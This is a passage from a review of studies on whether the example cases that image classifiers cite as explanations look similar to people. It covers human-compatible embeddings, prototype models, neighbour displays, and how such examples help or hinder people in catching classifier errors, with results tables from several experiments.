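The last column comes from a separate experiment in which people learned to sort 120 rocks into ten types. Sanders and colleagues used a formula based on Shepard's law to predict how people sorted the rocks, including their mistakes. Distances based on GPT-4o's ratings gave better predictions than distances based on human ratings. They suggest that the model's ratings are a less noisy version of human ones, which is plausible when the human ratings are so sparse. The advantage nearly disappeared (92.8% against 92.1%) when they added five more properties rated by people and let the formula weight each dimension.

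Ogg and colleagues compared models with eight people who had each rated how closely related 67 objects were, pair by pair. GPT-4o came closest to the group's average, but it matched individuals only moderately well, and none of the models varied as the people did. An overseer whose sense of similarity is unusual will therefore find a model's matches less convincing than the group figures suggest.

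### Words and mixed pairs

Many systems retrieve text as well as images. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, tested 12 embedding models on both. They showed 115 people two pairs of items at a time and asked which pair was more similar, so the chance level is 50%. A pair could be two words, two pictures, or a word and a picture.

The seven text models, tested only on words, agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons. The five models that handle both text and images (four versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP) scored 52% to 57% overall. They did best with pairs of pictures (59% to 64%), worse with mixed pairs (52% to 56%) and worst with pairs of words, where some fell below 50%. Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to match pictures with text may blur fine distinctions between words.

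These scores are low, but people hardly agreed with one another either. The researchers had paired the words at random, so a participant might have to choose between two pairs whose words had almost nothing in common. In the 161 comparisons with exactly two human answers, the answers agreed only 52.8% of the time. Most of these were probably mixed comparisons, since the 672 mixed comparisons received 917 judgments in total and the other 200 received 1,958.

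The paper gives no noise ceiling, but the agreement rate allows a rough estimate. If a share *p* of people choose the more popular option, two people will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 52.8% corresponds to a *p* of about 62%, which is the best score any model could expect. The ceiling is lower if some comparisons are easier than others. The estimate is uncertain with so few comparisons, but it suggests that disagreement among people accounts for much of the gap between 100% and the 52% to 56% for mixed pairs.

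### Matches by relation

None of these tests separates relations from attributes, so a model could match people well on ordinary objects and still miss the relational similarity between a row of burning matches and a ripening banana. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by searching a collection of about 28,000 images for the closest match to each of 1,000 query images, using several measures of similarity. GPT-4o then scored each match from 0 to 10 for relational similarity, with instructions to disregard appearance.

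LPIPS, a measure of visual resemblance, averaged 4.56, DINO 5.14 and CLIP 5.91. The researchers' own model, relsim, averaged 6.77. They trained it on captions that describe the logic of a picture without naming the objects, such as "transformation of {subject} over time". CLIP may have done better than DINO because some ordinary captions also describe pictures abstractly.

An AI judge might be biased, so the researchers also asked people which of two retrieved images was relationally closer to the query. They collected about 900 answers for each rival method. People preferred relsim's image to every rival's, choosing it 42.5% to 60.7% of the time depending on the rival. Its share was below half in some comparisons because people could also answer that the two images were the same.

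The test was designed to bring out this difference. A filter selected the query images for having an interesting pattern or logic, and kept only about seven in every thousand. The results therefore show what standard measures miss when relations matter, but not how often relations matter in practice. For the earlier X-ray whose patch touched the heart, a search by standard measures would probably return case E, the lookalike, instead of case F.

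### From average agreement to a cited case

Random triplets remain a standard test. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), for example, uses 4.58 million THINGS judgments to compare 162 vision models. But random triplets almost never include the images that an explanation would show. If a hospital has 10,000 stored X-rays, a triplet made of the new X-ray and two random stored ones has a 1 in 5,000 chance of including the new X-ray's nearest neighbour, so the model's score depends almost entirely on images the doctor will never see.

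A cited case may resemble the new one more closely than the average score suggests, because networks tend to give nearly identical pictures nearly identical embeddings. It may also resemble it less, because a search picks the highest similarity out of thousands and so favours images that the model overrates. Suppose ten of the 10,000 stored X-rays look like the new one and get high scores. If the model wrongly gives equally high scores to 0.5% of the rest, or about 50 images, the top result has only a 1 in 6 chance of looking like the new X-ray, even though the model judged 99.5% of the images correctly.

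The fine triplets in Levels are closer to what an overseer sees, since a case cited to justify a label normally comes from the predicted class. The choice of model matters a great deal on these triplets. ViT-L and DINOv1 both score above 90% at class boundaries, so either should usually find a neighbour of the right class. Within a class, ViT-L agrees with people 40.8% of the time, not far above chance, while DINOv1 agrees 62.9% of the time. A developer who chose ViT-L for its class-boundary score would have little reason to expect people to find its cited cases the most similar. Even the fine triplets differ from what an overseer sees, because they use random members of a class, while a search returns the closest ones.

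Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, focus on smaller differences between pictures because, they say, current models can already handle larger ones. They used image generators to make three variations on a scene, then asked people which was the odd one out in a particular respect, such as colour, pose or background. The dataset has more than a million judgments on about 24,000 triplets. On these triplets, even the strongest vision-language models often disagreed with people about a specified aspect. The pictures are artificial, and the researchers dropped any aspect that most annotators couldn't judge, but the result suggests that models still have trouble with the close comparisons that explanations depend on.

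*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from a task closer to the overseer's. People saw a query image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned these choices into triplets, with the query as context. In one example, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities groups the two vehicles, but when the query is a deer, people group the dog and the cart because both pictures contain animals.

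Letting the query change the similarities improved the models' odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15%. An ordinary nearest-neighbour search doesn't make this adjustment, because the distance between two embeddings doesn't depend on what else is shown. Converting the choices into triplets also means the scores don't directly show whether people would have picked the model's nearest neighbour. Testing that requires showing people the cases the software retrieves.

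## What happens when the cited cases do not look similar to people?

An overseer who sees no resemblance between a new case and the cited one might ignore the cited case, misread it or reject a sound answer. To test whether the mismatch itself causes errors, researchers have to vary how well the cited cases fit human similarity judgments and keep the rest of the task the same. Few studies do this, and most either measure mismatch and errors without varying the mismatch or vary something else, such as how familiar the pictures are. Liu and colleagues came closest in a realistic task by building two embeddings for the same images and showing people neighbours from one or the other.

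### Teaching a classifier what people find similar

The first embedding came from an ordinary image classifier. For the second, Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on class labels and human similarity judgments together. They collected the judgments as triplets, in which a crowdworker saw a reference picture and chose which of two others looked more like it. Eighty people answered 50 questions each about butterflies and moths (4,000 triplets), and 100 people answered 20 each about chest X-rays (2,000 triplets).

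Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = λ × (classification loss) + (1 − λ) × (triplet loss)

The classification loss falls as the network gives the correct label a higher probability. For a reference picture r, the picture p that the person chose and the picture q that the person passed over, the triplet loss is

max(d(r, p) − d(r, q) + 1, 0)

where d is the Euclidean distance between embeddings. This loss reaches zero only when the chosen picture is at least one unit closer to the reference than the other picture is. With λ = 1 the result is an ordinary classifier. With λ = 0 it is a model of human similarity that can't assign labels. Liu and colleagues used λ = 0.5 and called the result a human-compatible representation.

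Suppose the X-ray at (6, 5) in the first table were a training image, with A at a distance of 1.41 and B at 5.00. If a crowdworker chose A as more similar, the triplet loss would be zero, since 1.41 − 5.00 + 1 is negative. If the crowdworker chose B, the loss would be 5.00 − 1.41 + 1 = 4.59, and training would move B closer to the X-ray and A farther away. Class labels alone would not train the network to place one nearer than the other, because both are pneumonia cases.

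Triplets can also contradict the labels. In about 16% of the butterfly and moth triplets and 21% of the X-ray triplets, people chose a picture from the wrong class over one from the right class. Liu and colleagues removed these triplets before training the butterfly and moth model that they tested on people. Removing them could have given the network extra information about the labels, so they ran a simulation, with a program in place of the human judge, to check whether this explained the model's results. With the ordinary classifier's neighbours, the program labelled 89.7% of cases correctly. Adding triplets derived purely from the labels reduced this to 72.3%, while adding triplets whose two candidates came from the same class, and so gave no information about labels, raised it to 96.0%.

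### What people did with the neighbours

The butterfly and moth collection had 200 pictures of four species, and the researchers kept 40 of the pictures for testing. The X-ray collection had 3,166 images, half of them showing pneumonia. The ordinary classifier correctly labelled 97.5% of the test pictures and 97.3% of the test X-rays.

Participants saw a test image with one example from each class and decided which class the test image belonged to, without seeing the model's prediction. Some groups had neutral support, which showed the nearest example from each class. Others had the persuasive policy, which showed the farthest example from the other class. Another group saw a random example from each class. When the images were of butterflies and moths, each group had 30 people.

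| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, human-compatible | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Neutral, ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Persuasive, human-compatible | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Persuasive, ordinary classifier | 79.5% | 77.0% |

On butterflies and moths, people did much better with random pictures than with the ordinary classifier's neighbours. On X-rays, its neighbours were about as good as random ones (the difference was not significant). So a model can be right 97% of the time and still choose cases that convey almost none of what it has learned.

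Participants labelled pictures with the help of examples and without seeing the model's answer, whereas an overseer has to accept or reject that answer. The ordinary classifier was also wrong about only one of the 40 butterfly and moth test pictures. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of neighbours can make people's judgments much worse, but it doesn't measure how often people would accept a wrong answer because of it.

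### Why did accuracy rise so much?

The human-compatible neighbours barely looked more similar to people. When Liu and colleagues showed 30 people the two models' same-class neighbours for each butterfly or moth, they chose the human-compatible one 53.2% of the time (±3 points). For X-rays the figure was 51.6% (±7 points), which is indistinguishable from chance. It seems odd that such a slight preference accompanied a 35-point gain in accuracy.

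Part of the answer is that the preference test left out half of what people saw in the main experiment. Suppose the new picture is a butterfly, and to a person it seems 3.1 units away from the ordinary classifier's butterfly and 3.0 from the human-compatible classifier's. Hardly anyone would notice the difference. But if the ordinary classifier's moth seems 2.9 units away and the human-compatible classifier's moth seems 4.0, someone who goes by resemblance will answer "moth" with the ordinary classifier's pair and "butterfly" with the human-compatible classifier's pair.

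The results in the table confirm that the choice of example from the other class affects accuracy. For a given embedding, the neutral and persuasive policies show the same nearest example of the predicted class and differ only in the other-class example. With the ordinary classifier, switching from the nearest to the farthest other-class example raised accuracy by 19 points on butterflies and moths and by 13 points on X-rays.

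This doesn't fully explain the gain, though. Before recruiting participants, Liu and colleagues tried the two butterfly and moth embeddings on a simulated judge, a model trained only on the human triplets. It rated the human-compatible embedding's same-class neighbour closer than the other embedding's in 70% of cases, and its other-class neighbour closer in 97.5%. If people saw the pictures the same way, the human-compatible neighbours would have made the wrong answer more tempting. The simulated judge labelled 87.5% of the pictures correctly with either embedding, whereas real people scored 95.3% with the human-compatible one and 60.5% with the other. The simulation clearly missed something, and nobody asked people to compare the other-class examples.

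With the human-compatible embedding, the farthest other-class example made people slightly more accurate. It should have made them less accurate if a closer contrasting picture makes the relevant differences easier to find, as Gentner and Markman's experiments with word pairs would suggest. The experiment is good evidence that training on human judgments improved the choice of cases, but much weaker evidence about why it did.

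The size of the butterfly and moth effect is also uncertain. With 40 test pictures, each accounts for 2.5 points of accuracy, so the whole difference amounts to about 14 pictures. Because 30 people looked at the same 40 pictures, the average for those pictures is precise, but it is weak evidence about other pictures. The X-ray gain of 15 points comes from a much larger collection and is probably a better guide, though it is unclear how much closer to human judgment the new embedding was. A table in the appendix lists 58.8% agreement with held-out human choices for the ordinary classifier and 60.2% for the best version, but the accompanying text gives 72.2% for the best version.

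### When human similarity is a poor guide

The X-ray participants were laypeople. Like the people who supplied the triplets, they had brief instructions on where to find the heart and lungs. Liu and colleagues warn that crowdworkers may judge by whatever stands out and miss the feature that matters most. They expect the method to help experts too, but did not test it with them.

Their simulation shows what happens if the judge looks at the wrong features. It used pictures of two fictional insect species that differ in head and body size, while tail length and texture are unrelated to species. The researchers varied how much weight the simulated judge gave each of these four features. The first column below shows how often the judge would be right if it copied the label of the training picture it found most similar.

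| Judge's own sense of similarity | Neutral, ordinary classifier | Neutral, human-compatible | Persuasive, human-compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (sees only tail and texture) | 75.3% | 75.9% | 100% |
| 92% | 89.7% | 94.9% | 100% |
| 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing neighbours to suit a judge who saw only irrelevant features brought practically no benefit under neutral support, but under the persuasive policy the same judge gave the right answer every time. The classifier was always right in this simulation. If it had been wrong, choosing pictures the same way would presumably have led the judge to the wrong answer just as reliably.

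### Changing the mismatch by degrees

Liu and colleagues compared two embeddings that differed in several ways, including length (50 numbers versus 512 for butterflies and moths). Changing only the mismatch is a cleaner test of cause and effect. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) did this in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, using an artificial task in which 480 people learned from a machine teacher.

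The teacher knew the class of every item on a grid and revealed one labelled example per class. The learner had to label the rest. The researchers could rearrange one grid so that items close together for the teacher were far apart for the learner. For example, the teacher might reveal an item from the middle of the red group. If that item sat among blue ones on the learner's grid, a learner who copied the nearest label would call those blue items red. In one version the items were only positions on the grid, and in another they were stick-figure dinosaurs whose features varied with their position.

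People were generally more accurate when the two grids agreed more, but this was less clear when each class filled a column of the grid. Many people did not copy the nearest label in that case, and some filled in the grid with regular patterns instead. Sucholutsky and colleagues also calculated how the results would change if the teacher had some labels wrong. A teacher with every label right and an alignment of 0.3 was about as useful as one with 40% of its labels wrong and an alignment of 0.8.

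Because the researchers controlled the arrangement, this is strong evidence that a mismatch in similarity can cause errors among people who know the classes only from the examples. A radiologist also has prior knowledge that could correct a misleading example, and an answer from the model to check.

### Prototype matches that people don't see

Prototype models offer another test because they base their decisions on the similarity between a stored patch and a new picture. Hoffmann and colleagues had argued from examples that ProtoPNet's matches could look wrong to people. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, measured this with ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Both models identified 200 bird species, and each study had 50 online participants.

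Participants rated how similar each prototype was to the matching region of the new picture. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, so the scores were almost useless for predicting whether people would find the two patches similar. The ProtoPNet results are rank correlations, apparently with the model's best match counted as rank 1, so agreement would produce a negative number. The correlations were −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, and neither was significant. The significance levels imply that each figure is based on only about ten data points, too few to rule out moderate agreement. The evidence that the model's scores differ from human judgments is therefore better for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet.

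In a separate task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that knowledge of birds would not help. They also ran the task with GradCAM and BagNet, two methods that colour the important regions of the new picture and show no other cases.

| Explanation | Cites other cases | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
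|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | yes | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | yes | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| GradCAM | no | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | no | 75.6% | 57.6% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions from both prototype models. The similarity gap may not be the cause, since people accepted wrong predictions at similar or higher rates when the explanation cited no cases. Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance to confirmation bias, the tendency to believe a prediction once it comes with an explanation. They had no group without explanations, because a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation would have given participants nothing to judge. So we can't tell from the study how much the explanations increased people's acceptance of errors.

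In a harder task, participants saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the model's prediction was correct, participants identified it 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so unfamiliarity with decision trees does not explain ProtoTree's low score. ProtoTree had both the lower score and the clearer mismatch, which fits the idea that mismatch does harm. But the models also differ in how they reach a decision and in how the study displayed it, and comparing only these two cannot separate the possible causes.

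Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one.

### What survives the criticism of HIVE

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to HIVE's use of a rating scale to measure similarity. People may not agree on what each point of the scale means, so a near-zero correlation could partly reflect noisy ratings. HIVE also marked the patches with the models' imprecise default rectangles and hid the models' scores from participants. It tested only two prototype models, on one set of images.

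Davoodi and colleagues replaced the rating scale with a simpler choice. Participants saw two matches at a time, each showing a prototype beside the region it matched, and chose the match whose two regions were closer in concept. They could also answer "both" or "none". An outline followed the shape of the region that responded most strongly. The researchers tested six prototype models on birds, cars, and cats and dogs, using only the prototypes that mattered most to each decision. They asked separately whether the prototypes showed a relevant, identifiable part of the subject.

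| Model | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |

The gap between model and human similarity judgments remains when the method changes. Even the best model's matches looked similar to people less than half the time. Nearly all of ProtoTree's prototypes were acceptable, but only about a third of its matches looked similar, so the problem is mainly in the comparison rather than the stored patches. The percentages may be somewhat too low, because the instructions also asked participants to choose the closer of the two matches, and some may have left out a reasonable match because the other was better.

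People could still predict ProtoPNet's decisions when the patches it matched did not look similar to them. In a third experiment, participants saw the ten prototypes that had responded most strongly, each with its relative score and a number identifying its species. They predicted the model's answer 96.0% of the time on pictures where those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce its decision. Someone could do well at this by adding up the scores for each species without looking at the patches. A person can therefore predict a model's answer without having any idea whether it is right.

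### Familiar and unfamiliar symbols

People can also fail to judge a resemblance because they don't know which differences matter. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, compared handwritten digits in two scripts, the ordinary numerals 0 to 9 and those of Kannada, a language of southern India. Their 96 participants were native English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland. Before each part of the study, participants saw a typical image of every symbol with its name. They then saw a symbol, the classifier's label and the three nearest neighbours from the training data, and rated how strongly they agreed that the label was correct. Nine of the 21 labels in each script were wrong.

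| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average agreement with wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average rated helpfulness of examples for wrong labels (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

(The percentages seem to leave out neutral answers.) People missed more than half of the errors in the unfamiliar script. They spent no longer on those errors than on errors in familiar digits (about 15.4 seconds for both), and they rated the examples at least as helpful.

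Ford and Keane matched the two sets of images on how closely the symbols and their neighbours resembled the typical image of their class. This did not compare the neighbours with the new symbol itself, but the obvious difference between the two scripts was how well people knew them. Someone who has read digits since childhood knows that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2, but has no such knowledge of Kannada and can't tell a harmless variation from a different number. The result is good evidence that unfamiliarity makes errors harder to spot when examples are on the screen, but not that a similarity gap does, because the researchers did not vary the gap. Everyone also saw examples, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have done better or worse without them.

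### Typical examples instead of close ones

Three years later, Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, kept the Kannada script and changed the examples. When a label is wrong, an ordinary search of the predicted class brings up the members of the wrong class that are closest to the new symbol, which is the evidence most favourable to the error. The new method looks for typical members of the class instead:

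1. Software estimates which regions of the image matter most for recognising each class.
2. It makes a standard image for the class by taking the median value of every pixel across the class's training images.
3. It ranks the training images of the predicted class by how little they differ from the standard image in the important regions, and shows the best three.

The new symbol affects the choice of examples mainly through the label the classifier gave it, because the ranking formula does not include the symbol itself. As expected, the chosen examples were farther from the new symbol than ordinary neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the standard image (4.14 against 5.55).

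The study randomly assigned about 98 participants to see one of two kinds of example, so about half saw each kind if the assignment was even. The participants judged 36 labels, 18 of which were incorrect.

| | Ordinary neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average agreement with correct labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Labels judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
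| Time per label | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

People who saw typical examples were more doubtful of wrong labels and no less convinced by correct ones, which is what an overseer needs. Their trust in the system did not differ significantly from the other group's. The improvement was modest, and it was measured on one dataset of clean, centred digits.

Liu and colleagues found that neighbours chosen with the help of human similarity judgments made people more accurate, whereas Ford and Keane found that people did better with examples farther from the new image. The two results are compatible if people benefit from cited cases that look like the new one when the label is right and unlike it when the label is wrong. Ordinary neighbours from the predicted class would make that difference harder to see, and typical examples would make it somewhat clearer. Ford and Keane measured distance by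 computer and did not ask participants how similar the examples looked, so this explanation remains a reasonable guess.

### Predicting when a classifier will fail

An overseer who can predict where a model is likely to fail knows which answers to check. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would correctly label pictures as baseball or not baseball. Most of the non-baseball pictures showed other sports. Participants judged three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each one. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours. The researchers had arranged for these neighbours to often come from the other class.

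| Average correct predictions out of 20 | Without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First block (neither group saw neighbours) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second block | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third block | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The neighbours helped, but in the last block the group with neighbours scored only 0.3 more than someone would have by always predicting that the classifier was right. That strategy would have scored 14 in every block, because the classifier was right about 14 pictures in each.

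The benefit was larger for pictures where more of the four neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier had chosen. When few of them did, people who saw the neighbours tended to do worse than people who didn't. Participants seem to have used the neighbours' class to predict the classifier's answer, and to have gone wrong when the two differed. This pattern is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because the pictures may have differed in other ways too.

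People also labelled the pictures less accurately when they saw the neighbours. In the first block, before any neighbours appeared, the group that would later see them labelled 98.9% of the pictures correctly. This fell to 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, when the neighbours were shown, while the other group stayed at about 98%. For one picture, only 56% of people with neighbours gave the correct label, compared with 99% of those without. Since both groups saw the same pictures, the neighbours are the likely cause. Recognising baseball takes no special training, so even people who know a subject well can lose accuracy when they are shown the cases a model treats as similar.

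The study doesn't show whether neighbours that looked more alike would have done less harm. Glasgow and colleagues reduced each embedding from 4,096 numbers to two to make a map of all the pictures, then took the nearest points on the map. This reduction inevitably distorts some distances, so some of the odd neighbours may have come from the map and not from the classifier's original embeddings.

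## When do similar-looking cases expose or hide a model's errors?

An overseer can also go wrong when the cited case looks like the new one, because the correct label may depend on a difference that the overseer doesn't notice or doesn't know is important. Bringing the model's similarity judgments closer to people's can't prevent this kind of error, and may make it more common by making the cited cases more convincing.

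### Two terns

The elegant tern and the Caspian tern are both white seabirds with grey wings and black caps, but the Caspian tern's bill is thick and red, while the elegant tern's is thinner and more orange. Suppose a classifier mislabels an elegant tern as a Caspian tern, and the explanation shown is the most similar Caspian tern photograph in its collection. Almost everything in the two photographs matches. The bills differ slightly, but so do the light and the birds' poses, and someone who knows neither species can't tell which difference matters.

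Suppose the person rates how closely the new bird matches each cited case from 0 to 10, and accepts any label whose case scores at least 7.

| Cited case | Match with the new bird (an elegant tern) | Decision if the person sees only this case |
|---|---|---|
| Pelican | 3 | reject "pelican" |
| Caspian tern | 8 | accept "Caspian tern" |
| Elegant tern | 9 | accept "elegant tern" |

The person catches the error if the classifier answers "pelican", but not if it answers "Caspian tern". Seeing both terns would help, because the elegant tern is the better match and the two cited birds have obviously different bills. But if the new bird were a Caspian tern, an elegant tern in the same pose might score 9 against the cited Caspian tern's 8, and the person would reject a correct label.

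The scores are invented, but people do make this mistake. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) reports that 13 participants accepted the label "Caspian tern" for an elegant tern after seeing similar-looking Caspian terns, and 21 accepted "western gull" for a California gull.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

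By this reasoning, neighbours should expose errors when the wrong class looks clearly different from the right one and hide them when the two look much the same. An experiment in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) allows this comparison. About half of the 320 lay participants judged a classifier's labels for ImageNet pictures, which show a thousand kinds of object and animal. The rest judged the same classifier's labels for pictures of 120 breeds of dog.

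Everyone saw a picture, the classifier's label for it and a confidence score, which is the classifier's estimate of how likely the label is to be correct. One group saw only these. Another group also saw the three training pictures from the predicted class that were closest to the new picture. The remaining groups saw heat maps that highlighted parts of the picture. The table shows the results for ordinary photographs.

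| | ImageNet: score only | ImageNet: with neighbours | Dogs: score only | Dogs: with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 85.6% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 79.6% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.8% | 63.3% | 41.7% | 33.0% |

Seeing neighbours made people more likely to accept correct labels for both ImageNet and dog images. It also helped them reject slightly more of the wrong ImageNet labels, but with dogs it led them to accept two thirds of the wrong breeds. In one ImageNet example, the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, and the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. A dog's neighbours often came from a breed that a layperson could hardly tell from the right one, as with mountain dogs and Gordon setters.

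The evidence that neighbours do harm is firmer than the evidence that they help. Across all the dog pictures, including some the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, people shown neighbours did significantly worse than people shown only the score. On ImageNet, neighbours significantly beat two of the three kinds of heat map, but the paper reports no significant advantage over the score alone.

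The researchers also chose wrong labels at three levels of confidence. The next table shows how many of them people rejected.

| Classifier's confidence in the wrong label | ImageNet: score only | ImageNet: with neighbours | Dogs: score only | Dogs: with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 67.0% | 56.0% |
| 40% to 60% | 59.2% | 55.0% | 32.8% | 24.6% |
| 80% or more | 43.2% | 44.8% | 25.9% | 18.8% |

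Almost all the benefit on ImageNet came from errors with low confidence scores, where the score already gave a warning. Neighbours hardly helped with confident errors, where an overseer most needs help. On dogs, they made judgments worse at every confidence level. Each figure rests on only about a hundred judgments, so the smaller differences could be chance. Some of the medium-confidence ImageNet "errors" may also not be errors, since the researchers found that about 63% of the ones that people with neighbours misjudged had debatable official labels.

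A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have drawn the opposite conclusion about dogs. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurate people would be on the classifier's usual mix of correct and wrong labels. Accuracy was highest when people saw neighbours, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a program that accepted every label above a fixed confidence. Most of the classifier's labels were correct and confident, and people who saw neighbours accepted 97.5% of those, while people who saw only the confidence score accepted 86.7%. This gain outweighed the extra errors that people with neighbours missed.

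### Neighbours that decide the answer

In the dog experiment, the software looked up the neighbours after the classifier had chosen its label, so the explanations may have been unfaithful. The 2022 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues makes it less likely that this caused the poor results, because one of its classifiers used neighbours to choose the label. It found the 20 training pictures closest to the new one and chose the most common class among them. The screen showed up to five of those 20 pictures, all from the chosen class.

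About 60 people used each display to judge labels for 200 species of bird, and half of the labels were wrong. Those who saw the voting neighbours accepted 81.5% of all labels, including about 96% of the correct ones and 66.8% of the wrong ones, so a faithful explanation can still hide errors.

People who saw an ordinary classifier's label and confidence score, without neighbours, rejected 41.2% of wrong labels. This comparison is not quite fair, because each group judged a different classifier's mistakes. A classifier that decides by neighbours makes a mistake when the wrong class is the most common among the nearest pictures, so its errors nearly always come with plausible-looking neighbours. The same problem affects the ImageNet half of the experiment, where people who saw no neighbours judged 81.6% of labels correctly and those who saw them judged 75.8% correctly. The 2021 experiment is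 better evidence on ImageNet, because all its groups judged the same classifier's labels.

In both experiments, all participants, including those who weren't shown neighbours, saw a few pictures of the predicted class before each judgment (usually three, but six for birds). These pictures did not depend on the new picture, so the experiments measure the effect of adding the closest cases to ordinary examples. For dogs, adding the closest cases made people worse at catching errors.

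### Marking the parts that match

Two other classifiers in the 2022 experiment compared parts of pictures. Each re-ranked the 50 nearest training pictures by how well five small patches matched patches of the new picture, then chose the most common class among the top 20. Some groups saw up to five pictures from that class, with boxes around the matching patches. Other groups saw the same pictures without the boxes, which isolates the boxes' effect.

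The table shows the bird results for the classifier that did best with boxes. For the group without boxes, the paper gives overall accuracy and overall acceptance. The other two figures follow from these because half of the labels were wrong.

| | Boxes hidden | Boxes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 92.7% | 86.0% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 38.8% | 53.5% |
| All labels judged correctly | 65.7% | 69.7% |

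The boxes made people reject more labels, both correct and incorrect, but general suspicion alone doesn't explain the increase. If people had rejected extra labels at random until they caught 53.5% of the errors, they would have rejected about 30% of the correct labels, but they rejected only 14%. With the other part-matching classifier, the boxes raised the share of errors caught from about 35% to 50%.

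Nguyen and colleagues suggest that marking similarities helped people find errors because some boxes fell on the background or on uninformative patches, which may have made people doubt the match. If so, the boxes helped by exposing a poor reason for the similarity, much as a faithful caption would. This hypothesis fits the ImageNet results less well, since the boxes made no significant difference there.

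Boxes around matching parts don't mark the part that differs. Twenty people accepted the label "loggerhead shrike" for a great grey shrike when shown the boxes, and 19 accepted it without them. The boxes can also mislead people when the label is correct. Many of the correct labels that most people rejected were for photographs that hid a distinguishing feature, such as the markings on a field sparrow's belly.

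### Showing the rival classes

Another remedy for cases like the tern example is to show the classes that the model might have confused with its answer. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests this on the same 200 bird species. Its display, "probable-class nearest neighbours", shows the closest training picture from each of the five classes that the model ranks as most likely. In the paper's example, the model's answer is "Caspian tern", and the display shows a Caspian tern next to birds of four other species. (The paper's introduction gives 81.5% as the rate at which people in the earlier experiment accepted wrong labels, but that figure also covers correct labels.)

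Each person judged 30 labels. Thirty-three people saw five neighbouring pictures from the predicted class, and 27 saw one from each of the five most likely classes.

| | Five cases from the predicted class | One case from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| All labels judged correctly | 54.55% | 64.58% |

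Rival classes more than doubled the share of errors that people caught. The ten-point gain in overall accuracy slightly overstates the improvement, because 53% of the labels in the first group were wrong, compared with 50% in the second, and people in both groups were worse at rejecting wrong labels than at accepting correct ones. With equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, the scores would have been 56.6% and 64.5%, a gain of eight points.

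As with the boxes, part of the change came from people being more willing to reject labels, but they also became better at telling correct labels from incorrect ones. If the extra rejections had been random, catching 49% of the errors would have meant rejecting about 41% of the correct labels. People rejected only half that many.

Rival classes can help only if the right answer is usually among them. The researchers' figures for their base classifier suggest that it was. Its top prediction was right for 85.9% of the birds, and its top five included the right species for 97.5%. So when the top prediction was wrong, the right species was among the other four about 82% of the time. A model that had never learned the right class could not include it among its predictions, so the display would show only wrong answers.

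The experiment had far more errors than an overseer would normally meet. The model in the experiment was right about 88.6% of the test birds, so about 114 of every 1,000 labels would be wrong. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, the outcome would be:

| Out of 1,000 labels | Predicted class only | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (of 114) | 25 | 56 |
| Correct labels rejected (of 886) | 80 | 179 |

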